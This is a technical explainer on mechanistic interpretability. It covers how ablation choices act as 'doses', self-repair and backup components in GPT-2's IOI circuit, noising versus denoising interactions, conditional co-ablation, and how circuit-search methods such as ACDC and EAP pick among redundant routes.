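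The usual ablations each imply a dose, although the researcher doesn't choose it:

- Zero ablation sets v = 0, so the dose is 2m/Δ. It is neutral only if the midpoint happens to be zero.
- Mean ablation sets v to the reference average ā, so the dose is 2(m − ā)/Δ. With equal numbers of each answer, the doses average out at 0, but a single pair can be far from 0.
- Resampling from the same task gives a dose near +1 if the other prompt has the same answer and near −1 if it has the opposite one.

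In the worked example, A is 4 + s, so its midpoint is 4. When s is +1, a(x) is 5 and a(x′) is 3, so Δ is −2 and zeroing A gives a dose of 2 × 4/(−2) = −4. When s is −1, Δ is +2 and the dose is +4. B has a midpoint of 0, so zeroing it always gives a dose of 0.

| Replacement | Dose for A | Dose for B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4 or +4 | 0 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Resample, same answer | +1 | +1 |
| Resample, opposite answer | −1 | −1 |

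At dose λ, A signals λs while B still signals s, so the later component receives s(1 + λ). The score is 1 + λ, cut off at −1 and +1, so any dose of 0 or more leaves it at 1. A dose of −4 gives a score of −1 and a dose of +4 gives +1, which is why zeroing A lowered the average score from 1 to 0. Zero ablation seemed to distinguish A from B only because it gave them different doses.

The formula also shows why mean ablation can be erratic. Suppose a component's activation is 5.0 on one prompt and 4.8 on its partner, and its average is 4.5. The midpoint is 4.9 and the contrast is −0.2, so the dose is 2 × 0.4/(−0.2) = −4. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

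Doses between −1 and +1 are called the natural range, but this range is specific to one pair of prompts. The value 4.5 might be ordinary for the component on other prompts. A large dose means the replacement is large compared with the pair's own contrast, but the activation could still be on-distribution.

### The straight-line law

In the main experiment, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models with seven to nine billion parameters whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it claimed. For each model, the researchers first identified a "core" of one or two neurons that carried the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those of the opposite answer cut the models' preference for the right verdict by 53% to 57%.

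They then measured how much individual directions in later parts of the network contributed at each dose. A direction is a fixed vector that a single neuron writes to the residual stream, or a similar vector taken from the weights of an attention head or MLP block. To measure a direction's contribution, E, they set the core to dose λ and replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where they had set the core to the same dose relative to that prompt's own answer. E is how much this replacement lowers the model's preference for the right verdict, so it is positive when the direction supports that verdict and negative when it opposes it.

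Their proposed law is

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. If γ is positive, the direction is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. If γ is negative, it is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B acts as a counterweight, opposing whichever verdict the core pushes towards. Summed over the true and false statements of a pair, its contribution was about −2.1 in the clean model and +1.1 at a dose of −1. Linear interpolation gives about −0.5 at a dose of 0, so neutralising the core would remove most of the neuron's opposition without making it support the right verdict. The neuron supports the right verdict only when the core pushes towards the wrong one. Resampling the core from the opposite answer could therefore make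 the neuron look like a backup, although it opposes the core in both runs.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that the core could influence, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The median error was 9% of a direction's range, and the predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

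Directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This suggests that the slopes reflect the trained network's weights and not just the experiment. But alignment predicted only the size of the slope, not its sign, and it was about as strongly related to the direction's contribution in the clean model.

If the law holds, we should expect some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda called noise, because each resampling draw gives a different dose and a counterweight responds by a different amount. But Ahmad and colleagues didn't test this on ordinary text, which usually has no natural pair of opposite answers.

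Ahmad and colleagues also report that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response they examined, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure of roughly 30%, but the two figures measure different things. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's activation with one from the opposite answer, which should shrink the residual stream less than removing a head's contribution does.

### How far the law reaches

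The researchers got the count of 68 out of 81 by considering only directions whose weights strongly promoted or suppressed a word related to truth or falsity. The count doesn't measure how much of the repair these directions produce. In Qwen2.5-7B, the featured counterweight contributed −5.7 in the clean model, against a total preference of 18.8 for the right verdict. In Llama-3-8B, the equivalent figures were −0.10 and 7.8.

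The linear fit holds only for doses between −1 and +1, because the response levels off beyond that. The featured neuron in Qwen2.5-7B came to support the verdict only outside this range. At a dose of −1 it still opposed the verdict, with a contribution of about −1.0. The fit also predicts the responses at +½ and −½ well, which shows that the response is smooth, but these doses lie between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves might predict them too.

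A second test used the IOI circuit. The core was name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and the partner sentence was the same sentence with the names swapped. Ten of the circuit's other heads were in later layers, where the core could influence them.

| Head | Role given by Ahmad and colleagues | Slope γ | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 | yes |
| 11.2 | backup name mover | −0.127 | yes |
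| 10.2 | backup name mover | −0.084 | yes |
| 11.6 | backup name mover | −0.058 | yes |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 | yes |
| 11.10 | negative name mover | −0.035 | no |
| 11.9 | backup name mover | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.6 | backup name mover | −0.012 | no |
| 10.1 | backup name mover | −0.004 | no |

Seven of the ten heads follow the law, and all seven are counterweights. Head 11.10's response was curved, but it became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7, which relays most of the core's signal that 11.10 receives. The slopes of 10.1 and 10.6 were too close to zero to count. With a different reference run, all ten heads passed.

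Head 10.7 has a steeper slope than the other nine heads combined. A study led by McDougall, with McGrath, Rushing and Nanda among its co-authors, had already shown that this head suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. The head is a good example of a component that normally opposes the model's prediction but opposes it less after an ablation, which fits Wang and colleagues' observation that its effect turned positive.

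The backup name movers fit the law less well. Wang and colleagues thought four of their eight backups closely resembled name movers: 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10. These four are the most likely to take over the name movers' role, but 9.0 is in the same layer as the core and so can't respond to it, 10.1 and 10.6 have no reliable slope, and 10.10 has a very shallow one. Head 11.6 follows the law but isn't among the eight. The two experiments also used different ablations, since Wang and colleagues ablated 10.0 as well and used average activations instead of opposite-answer ones.

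Mean ablation gave a median dose close to 0 for both core heads, but it put 40% of prompt pairs outside the natural range for head 9.6, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Mean ablation therefore treats two heads with the same role quite differently, and for many pairs the law could not predict the effect.

### Recruitment or standing opposition

A negative slope doesn't by itself show that a component opposed the answer in the intact model. In the clean run, where the dose is +1, the law gives a contribution of own + γ. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the component contributes nothing in the clean run and 0.5 once the core is neutral. This fits the law exactly, but it is also how a backup would behave if it were inactive until the ablation. Wang and colleagues' backup heads were already slightly helpful before the ablation, so "opposition" is an odd description of them even if their slopes are negative.

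Reducing the primary signal gradually can help distinguish a backup component that switches on from one that always counteracts the signal. The first component's output would stay flat until the signal had been reduced by some amount and then jump, whereas the second's would change steadily from the first small reduction. In McGrath and colleagues' toy model of self-repair, a component contributes nothing while the primary signal is intact and replaces it completely as soon as the signal changes.

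But Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over hundreds of prompt pairs, and averaging can turn jumps into a straight line. Suppose a component jumps from 0 to 1 on every prompt, and the doses at which it jumps are spread evenly between +1 and −1 across prompts. As the dose falls from +1, the component has jumped on a quarter of the prompts by +½ and on half of them by 0, so the average rises in a straight line.

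| Component | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight with own = 0, γ = −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Quiet component with own = 0.5, γ = −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Switch at a dose of 0 on every prompt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switches at different doses, averaged | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

The second and fourth rows are identical, although one component responds gradually on every prompt and the other switches on abruptly. The averages do show that directions with a clearly negative contribution in the clean model, such as the Gemma neuron, were already in opposition before the ablation, but they can't rule out that a component with little contribution in the clean model became active only after it.

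Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some components may truly switch on after an ablation. They say a component would refute their account if it barely depended on the primary component in the clean model but became active after the ablation. To test for this, a researcher would lower the primary signal in small steps from +1 to 0, holding the LayerNorm factor fixed, and record the candidate's contribution separately on each prompt. If the contribution stays near zero over the first steps and then rises sharply, that would be evidence that the ablation switched the component on. A contribution that is already negative at +1 and shrinks toward zero in proportion to the primary signal would instead be evidence that the component was already opposing the primary one in the clean model.

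## Why ablating components one at a time misreads redundant routes

A backup component may have almost no measurable effect until a researcher ablates the component it backs up. Mueller argued that testing one component at a time can miss this redundancy. Researchers can detect it by also ablating components together and comparing the effects.

### AND, OR and ADDER relations

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify the connections in a circuit by how a receiving component combines its inputs. In an AND relation, the receiver is active only if all of its inputs are. In an OR relation, any one active input is enough. In an ADDER relation, the receiver sums its inputs, so each contributes separately.

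They build all three from a toy transformer with two attention heads. A later component receives the sum x of the heads' outputs, and its activation function determines the relation:

- AND: max(0, x − 1)
- OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − x)
- ADDER: max(0, x)

Suppose each head outputs 1. With the AND function, the receiver outputs 1, and zeroing either head reduces this to 0. With the OR function, the receiver also outputs 1, but only zeroing both heads reduces this to 0. With the ADDER function, the receiver outputs 2, and zeroing each head reduces this by 1.

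The table shows how much noising lowers the receiver's output and how much denoising raises it.

| Relation | Noising A | Noising B | Noising both | Denoising A | Denoising B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows match Heimersheim and Nanda's example, in which noising one component at a time misses an OR pair and denoising one at a time misses an AND pair. Chen and colleagues add that both noising and denoising detect an ADDER pair, and that most circuit discovery relies on noising. Methods that rely on noising therefore tend to miss OR relations, the kind we would expect between content-equivalent components.

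### One pair, four relations

The relation between two components also depends on the replacement value. In the worked example, A outputs 4 + s, B outputs s, and a later component clips (A − 4) + B to between −1 and +1. The table gives the average fall in the score from the intact model's score of 1.

| Replacement | Ablating A | Ablating B | Ablating both | Apparent relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
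| Mean: A = 4, B = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | OR |
| Flipped answer: A = 4 − s, B = −s | 1 | 1 | 2 | ADDER |
| Zero: A = 0, B = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | only A counts |
| Two below the mean: A = 2, B = −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | AND |

In the first three rows, the score drops for ablating one component are those worked out earlier. Mean-ablating both components leaves the output at 0 on every input. Flipping both makes the model give the wrong answer every time, so the score falls to −1. Zeroing B as well as A changes nothing, because the output is already stuck at −1. In the last row, replacing either component makes the sum s − 2, which also forces the output to −1. Random resampling lowers the score by 0.5 for either component alone and by 1 for both, which is another ADDER pattern.

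Every row of the table uses the same network, whose intact sum is 2s, twice what the later component needs to give a full-strength answer. Mean ablation of one component removes this surplus without reducing the output. The other replacements push the sum further, by adding either a false answer or a constant that acts like one.

The OR pattern from mean ablation is the best guide to whether one component's information is enough, because only mean ablation avoids spoofing here. Using the flipped input shows that the later component reads both A and B, but it makes each look indispensable.

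### Sorting the connections in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues classify connections in a trained model by running the same circuit search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. They label a connection AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search finds it, and ADDER if both do.

One study used three search methods to label edges as AND, OR or ADDER in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The corrupted prompts replaced the second "John" with another name, such as "Alice". To check the labels, the researchers removed one or two randomly chosen edges of the same type from each receiving component, 30 times per component. Removing two AND edges changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little, and removing two ADDER edges did much more than removing one. This comparison is useful evidence because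 the original labels did not depend on removing pairs of edges.

In the circuit that one of the searches found, the OR edges into a component almost always came from heads with the same role. For example, several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head. AND edges usually came from heads with different roles, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that fed an induction head. This fits the idea that OR edges come from interchangeable sources of the same information.

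Chen and colleagues also combined the two experiments in a single search. They compared the resulting circuits at equal sizes, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on IOI and two other tasks. Deleting the combined circuit damaged the model more than deleting the circuit found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined circuit included more of the redundant edges. The two circuits were about equally faithful overall, as expected when one member of each OR relation is enough for faithfulness. Chen and colleagues accept that this makes the combined circuit's practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

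The labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include ADDER edges that the denoising search left out, and the method will label them AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of edges, but this is an assumption about how to align them. The number of edges of each type also depends on the search method. One search found similar numbers of all three edge types, while the other two found far fewer OR edges, so the counts don't reliably estimate how much redundancy GPT-2 contains.

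### The interaction inside a noising effect

The difference between noising and denoising can itself measure how much a component depends on the rest of the model. Call a component's noising effect N and its denoising effect D. With a as the clean input, a′ as the corrupted one, c as the component and Y as the score, subtracting D from N gives

I = Y(a) − Y(a, with c as on a′) − Y(a′, with c as on a) + Y(a′)

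and therefore N = D + I.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call D the pure indirect effect, because only c changes while everything that bypasses it stays corrupted. They call I the mediated interaction, which measures how much more or less c matters when the rest of the model is clean. The equation is true by definition, but it shows why we can't treat a noising effect as the component's own contribution.

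Suppose the corrupted input in the worked example has no right answer, like the IOI prompts with three unrelated names, and that A outputs 4 and B outputs 0 on it. The score is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Giving A its corrupted output in the clean run leaves the score at 1, and giving A its clean output in the corrupted run raises the score to 1, because one working component is enough.

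- D = 1 − 0 = 1
- I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1
- N = 1 + (−1) = 0

Noising gives A a score of zero because the negative interaction cancels A's entire effect. In an AND pair, D is 0 and I is +1. In an ADDER pair, I is 0.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the corruption moves the component's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and the maximum curvature of the later computation. If the later computation is linear, its curvature is zero and so is the interaction.

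### When noising and denoising disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads by each effect and compared the rankings. On a subject–verb agreement task, where the two prompts differ by one word, the rank correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996. On IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

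The rankings for swapped names agree partly because both experiments fail to detect the same heads, so a high correlation does not mean that the rankings are right. Swapping the two names leaves the position signal unchanged, so heads that carry only position should hardly change. When noising uses swapped names, none of the circuit's four induction heads ranks in the top 26. When it uses unrelated names, one of them, head 5.5, ranks second.

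Benchmarks built from compiled programs can also hide the problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 transformers compiled with Tracr. A search method could perform well on these models without handling redundancy.

The next table shows some heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, using corrupted prompts with unrelated names. The values are changes in logit difference.

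| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| 9.0 | backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Name mover head 9.6 ranks second among the 144 heads under denoising but 142nd under noising, because corrupting it slightly improves the answer. A search based on noising could easily discard this head, even though it is one of the heads that copy the name to the output. Denoising, by contrast, underrates induction head 5.5. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name for the later heads to act on, so restoring this head alone has almost no effect.

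### Which components depend on each other

The four backup heads that behave most like name movers all have negative interactions. They rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. A negative interaction shows that a head matters less when the rest of the model is clean, but not which other components make it matter less, so it doesn't establish that each of these heads is a substitute for the name movers.

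To find out, we can compare the cost of ablating two components, or two groups, together with the sum of their separate costs:

J(A, B) = cost(A and B) − cost(A) − cost(B)

This joint interaction is positive for an OR pair, negative for an AND pair and zero for an ADDER pair. In the worked example, it equals the mediated interaction with its sign reversed, because A and B are the only components and neither takes the other's output as input.

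Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the three name movers and measured how much other heads then mattered. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 resemble name movers but mattered about as much as before. Head 10.2, which attends to both names, became more important, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. A head's resemblance to a name mover therefore poorly predicted whether it would matter more after the ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced activations with those from individual prompts with unrelated names, whereas Wang and colleagues had used averages over such prompts, so the two studies may find different backups.

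A negative joint interaction can also have more than one cause. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a negative interaction in all 36 pairs that combined an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head. These heads form a chain, with the S-inhibition heads passing on a signal from the earlier heads. Blocking the chain at one point leaves less for a second ablation to remove. Two parallel inputs in an AND relation produce the same pattern of ablation effects, so joint noising alone can't distinguish them from a chain.

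Partial redundancy is clearer in another task, where GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with an ending that should be greater than 32. Mean-ablating MLP block 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and mean-ablating block 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Resampling from paired prompts gave a similar excess of 0.194. Under both methods, the two blocks partly replace each other, although each also has a measurable effect alone.

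Joint effects can be so large that ablating more components does less damage. Replacing the outputs of the IOI circuit's 26 heads with activations from prompts with unrelated names lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The smaller ablation did more damage on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, so no single value describes their contribution.

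### Conditional co-ablation

Testing every set of components is infeasible, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a primary set S that the researcher supplies, such as the three name movers. It then searches for other components that become more important once S is ablated.

For each candidate u, it measures the effect of ablating u twice, once with S intact and once with S already ablated. The score is the growth in this effect:

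growth(u) = E(u, with S ablated) − E(u, with S intact)

E measures how much ablating u changes the logits. For each prompt, it is the variance of these changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities. It doesn't require a known right answer, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't affect it, because that would leave the probabilities unchanged. A component that matters equally in both conditions has a growth of zero. Scoring n candidates takes about 2n ablated runs.

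Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components separately in the intact model can miss a backup entirely. Suppose the model's logits are

z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q)b]w

where z₀ is the rest of the output and w is a pattern of logits that favours the right answer. The primary set gives q = 1 when it is intact and q = 0 when it is ablated. The backup has activation b = 1, or 0 when ablated. A second component n also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the formula.

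With q = 1, the formula reduces to z₀ + w for any value of b. Ablating the backup or n, or changing either slightly, has no effect. Their activations are also the same, so no score based on these three measurements can tell them apart. Once the primary set is ablated, the formula becomes z₀ + bw. Ablating the backup then removes w, while ablating n still has no effect.

This is the preemption case with the two assassins, because the backup acts only if the primary component fails. The proof concerns measuring each component separately in the intact model. Denoising could still reveal the backup if we first ablated both the primary set and the backup, because restoring the backup would then bring back w.

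### Recovering the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether the method could pick out the eight documented backup name movers from among 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small. With zero ablation, it reached an AUROC of 0.941, where guessing would give 0.5. The best standard method they applied to the intact model reached 0.665. Measuring effects only after ablating the name movers gave 0.758, so much of the improvement came from comparing the intact and ablated conditions. The result is weaker at the top of the ranking, where only four of the first eight heads were documented backups.

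Gong and colleagues tested whether other damage to the model would reveal the same backup heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in the output. Using these sets in place of the name movers gave an average AUROC of about 0.40, worse than chance. The backups became more important because the name movers were missing, not just because the model was damaged.

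The documented labels favour this method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their effects after ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference set without ablating the name movers. They looked for heads that attended to the right name and had weights suited to copying it, but contributed little directly in the intact model. They found five, three of which were documented backups. On this set, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444.

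However, ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers reached 0.955 on the same set, without any ablation. The proof does not rule this out, because this method compares components with each other instead of scoring each one separately. Real backups may also be detectable in the intact model, unlike the perfectly dormant backup in the proof.

The choice of replacement made little difference to the main result. In the appendix, Gong and colleagues report AUROC values for the documented backups.

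| Method | Zero | Mean | Resample | Random noise with matched mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

This is good evidence that, for this circuit, the method does not depend on zero ablation. The replacements may still give individual heads different scores, since quite different rankings can have similar AUROC values.

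Joint ablation confirms that the name movers and backups are redundant. Zeroing the eleven heads one at a time lowers the logit difference by amounts that add up to 0.67, but zeroing them together lowers it by 1.30, from 2.57. Zeroing the name movers alone lowers it by 0.28, and zeroing the backups alone lowers it by 0.30.

### Results in other models

No other model has a similarly documented set of backups, so Gong and colleagues used an indirect test on eight models from six families. They ablated each model's four strongest induction heads, together with ten more heads chosen by each search method, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing repeated sequences.

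Ablating the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than ablating randomly chosen heads in all eight models, by factors of 1.88 to 22.46. The factor averaged 6.70 across the families, slightly below the 6.86 for AtP*, a gradient-based method applied only to the intact model. Conditional co-ablation did better than AtP* in five of the models, though only barely in one. These results show that conditional co-ablation finds important heads in other models, but not that those heads are backups or that comparing two conditions is generally worth the extra runs.

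Gong and colleagues also tested whether growth predicted how much each head repaired. After ablating a primary set, they held one head at its intact output so that it could not respond, and measured the additional damage. The rank correlation between growth and this additional damage was positive in 11 of 12 tests, but averaged only 0.123.

### What growth can't show

Suppose we use mean ablation in the worked example, with B as the primary set. Ablating A has an effect of 0 while B is intact and 1 once B is ablated, so A's effect grows by 1. If A is the primary set instead, B's effect also grows by 1. For any two components, each one's effect grows by the same amount, the joint interaction J(A, B), whichever we ablate first. Gong and colleagues' measure of effect size is not always symmetric, but the underlying change in the logits is. Growth can therefore show that two components overlap,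 but not which is the primary and which is the backup. In this example neither is a backup, since the intact model uses both. Gong and colleagues leave the choice of the primary set to the researcher and describe finding it as a separate problem.

Zeroing A forces the output to −1, and zeroing B afterwards can't change it. B's effect therefore doesn't grow once A is zeroed, even though B carries the whole answer and could replace A if A were set to its average. B's effect doesn't grow with the flipped input either, because flipping each component lowers the output by 1 whether or not the other is flipped.

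If ablating the primary components destroys the behaviour outright, a lack of growth in other components' contributions is only weak evidence that no backups exist. The name movers avoid this problem because zeroing all three barely lowers the logit difference, so the effects of further ablations can still be observed.

A measure of only the size of a head's effect can also miss a change in its direction. Ablating the name movers made head 11.2 start to help, but its effect on the logit difference shrank in magnitude, so this measure would record a decline.

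### Random and adversarial subsets

A researcher who doesn't know the primary set can ablate random subsets instead. Suppose we ablate each component with probability one half and measure the average further drop in performance from ablating B. Under mean ablation, the drop is 0 when A is intact and 1 when A is ablated, for an average of 0.5. A has the same average, so the test detects both members of the OR pair. Under zero ablation, the averages are still 1 for A and 0 for B. Ablating random subsets therefore helps detect redundant components, but the result still depends on the replacement value.

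Ablating random subsets of components also becomes inefficient when many components are interchangeable. If any one of eleven components is enough to produce the behavior, ablating a particular one matters only when the other ten are already ablated. If each component is ablated independently with probability 1/2, this happens about once in 1,000 draws.

An adversarial test searches directly for damaging subsets of components. The researcher first proposes a circuit to keep intact. An optimiser then selects which of the remaining components to ablate to make the loss as high as possible. It can do this by giving each of these components an adjustable mask and updating the masks by gradient ascent.

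This is stricter than an ordinary faithfulness test, which ablates everything outside the circuit at once and so can miss errors that cancel. Suppose we add two components, P and Q, to the worked example. P outputs 3t and Q outputs −3t, where t is +1 or −1, random and independent of s. The later component adds both to its sum. They cancel in the intact model, so mean-ablating both does no damage, and a circuit containing only A and B passes the ordinary test. If the optimiser ablates P but leaves Q, the sum becomes 2s − 3t. The answer is then wrong half the time and the average score falls to 0, so the circuit fails the stricter test.

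The adversarial test reveals less about A and B themselves. The table shows the highest loss the optimiser can produce for each proposed circuit in the original example, without P and Q.

| Circuit kept intact | Mean ablation | Flipped answer | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Under mean ablation, the test shows that the model needs at least one of the two components, but either one alone passes as a complete circuit. With flipped answers, only the circuit that contains both passes. With zero ablation, A passes alone but B does not. Even ablating the most damaging subset can't establish which routes the intact model uses, because the replacement value determines which ablations do damage.

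If the optimiser can choose a different subset for every input, it may exploit random noise and break a correct circuit. Requiring one subset for a whole batch of inputs reduces this risk, but the optimiser may still find combinations of activations that never occur naturally and that open hidden pathways. A high adversarial loss could therefore come from an incomplete circuit or from the ablation itself. A low loss is strong evidence that the circuit works under that replacement, provided the optimiser has searched well.

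## How search algorithms keep one of several equivalent routes

To get a circuit for an adversarial test, many researchers now use a search algorithm instead of tracing the circuit by hand. The algorithm has to cut thousands of connections down to a small set that still reproduces the behaviour. A second route with the same information makes the circuit larger without making it more accurate, so the algorithm tends to discard one of the two. Which one it discards can depend on the value the ablation uses as a replacement, the order in which the algorithm tests connections, or chance.

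### ACDC step by step

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), a search that automates the patching experiments researchers had been doing by hand. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the direct connections between them.

1. The search starts with the full graph and sorts the nodes so that the output comes first.
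2. At each node, it goes through the incoming edges one at a time. By default, it tries edges from later layers before edges from earlier ones, and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones.
3. It temporarily replaces the signal on an edge with the signal from a paired corrupted input. Edges that it has already removed keep their corrupted signals.
4. If this increases the divergence from the full model's output by less than a threshold τ, it removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it restores the edge.

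If D(H) is the average KL divergence between the full model's output and that of the remaining graph H, ACDC removes edge e when

D(H without e) − D(H) < τ

Each test starts from the graph left by earlier removals, so every decision depends on the ones before it. The threshold limits the damage from each removal, but the total can be much larger. When Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on Pythia-410M, they set the threshold τ to about 0.00025, but the finished circuit had a divergence of 0.29, more than a thousand times the threshold.

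The rule also drops any edge whose removal improves the score. This is why Conmy and colleagues could not recover the negative name movers when they measured logit difference instead of KL divergence. With KL divergence, they recovered these heads only at very small thresholds.

ACDC can still find real structure. On the year-completion task, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But the search and the earlier researchers may both have missed other edges, and this overlap is little evidence either way.

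### Visiting order selects the route

In the worked example, A outputs 4 + s, B outputs s, and a later component clips (A − 4) + B to the range −1 to +1. Suppose ACDC tests the edges from A and B to that component, using mean ablation and comparing the fall in average score with a threshold of 0.1.

If ACDC tests A first, it replaces A with 4. The sum is still s and the score stays at 1, so ACDC removes A permanently. It then replaces B with 0. The sum is now 0 and the score falls from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps B. If ACDC tests B first, the score stays at 1 when it replaces B but falls when it then replaces A, so it removes B and keeps A.

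| Replacement | Circuit if A is tested first | Circuit if B is tested first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | B | A |
| Zero | A | A |
| Random resampling | A and B | A and B |
| Paired input that flips the answer | A and B | A and B |
| Paired input that keeps the answer | neither | neither |

The testing order matters here only under mean ablation. Under zero ablation, the search keeps A in either order because A holds the constant. With a larger group of interchangeable components, mean ablation would leave only the last one tested, so eleven equivalent heads would become a circuit of one head. That circuit would pass a faithfulness test but fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test.

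ACDC's default testing order makes its choice between equivalent routes partly arbitrary. If A and B are heads in the same layer, ACDC tests the higher-numbered one first, removes it, and keeps the other. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads' positions along with their weights does not change the model's function. Between layers, the same order favours the earlier of two equivalent components. Conmy and colleagues treat the order as a setting that researchers can choose, and report one case where it changed their results.

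Backup components are less of a problem for ACDC. Suppose a backup stays inactive as long as it receives the primary component's signal. Corrupting the edge from the primary to the output leaves that signal intact, so the backup stays inactive, the output gets worse, and ACDC keeps the primary's edge whichever edge it tests first. If a search replaced whole components instead and tested the primary first, the backup would become active and compensate, and the search would remove the primary and keep the backup, which the intact model doesn't use.

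### Gradient scores and learned masks

Testing every edge separately is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the effects at once from a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each activation. Li and Subramani give its score for a component c as

(c on the corrupted input − c on the clean input) × gradient of the score with respect to c, on the clean input

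The replacement affects the EAP score only through the difference in the first factor. In the worked example, the clean sum is 2s, which lies in the flat part of the clipping function, so the gradient is zero. EAP therefore gives both A and B a score of 0 whatever the replacement, while ACDC with mean ablation would keep one of them.

EAP-IG, a variant that uses integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points on a straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs. Suppose the corrupted input has no right answer, so that A outputs 4 and B outputs 0, and both outputs change steadily along the line. Halfway along, their sum reaches s and the clipped output stops changing. The average gradient is then half what it would be without clipping, so each component scores −0.5. The two scores add up to −1, which matches the full drop from removing both components.

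EAP-IG splits the credit equally between the two components. With eleven interchangeable components, each would get only about 0.09, and a search that keeps the highest scores could drop all eleven. The choice of replacement also affects the scores in two ways, because the corrupted input determines both the difference in activations and the start of the line between the two inputs. Points between those inputs are blends of word vectors that match no real text, so they may produce off-distribution activations.

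Other searches learn a mask. Conmy and colleagues adapted one called Subnetwork Probing, which gives each component a number m between 0 and 1 and sets its activation to

m × clean value + (1 − m) × replacement

Training adjusts these numbers to keep the output close to the full model's while penalising the use of many components. At the end, the search rounds each number to 0 or 1. With mean ablation in the worked example, the later component receives (m_A + m_B)s. With a modest penalty proportional to m_A + m_B, the loss is lowest wherever m_A + m_B = 1. The masks (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.4) are therefore equally good, and after rounding they keep A, B and A respectively. The starting values or random variation in training can decide whether the search keeps A or B. With zero ablation, only (1, 0) minimises the loss, so the search always keeps A.

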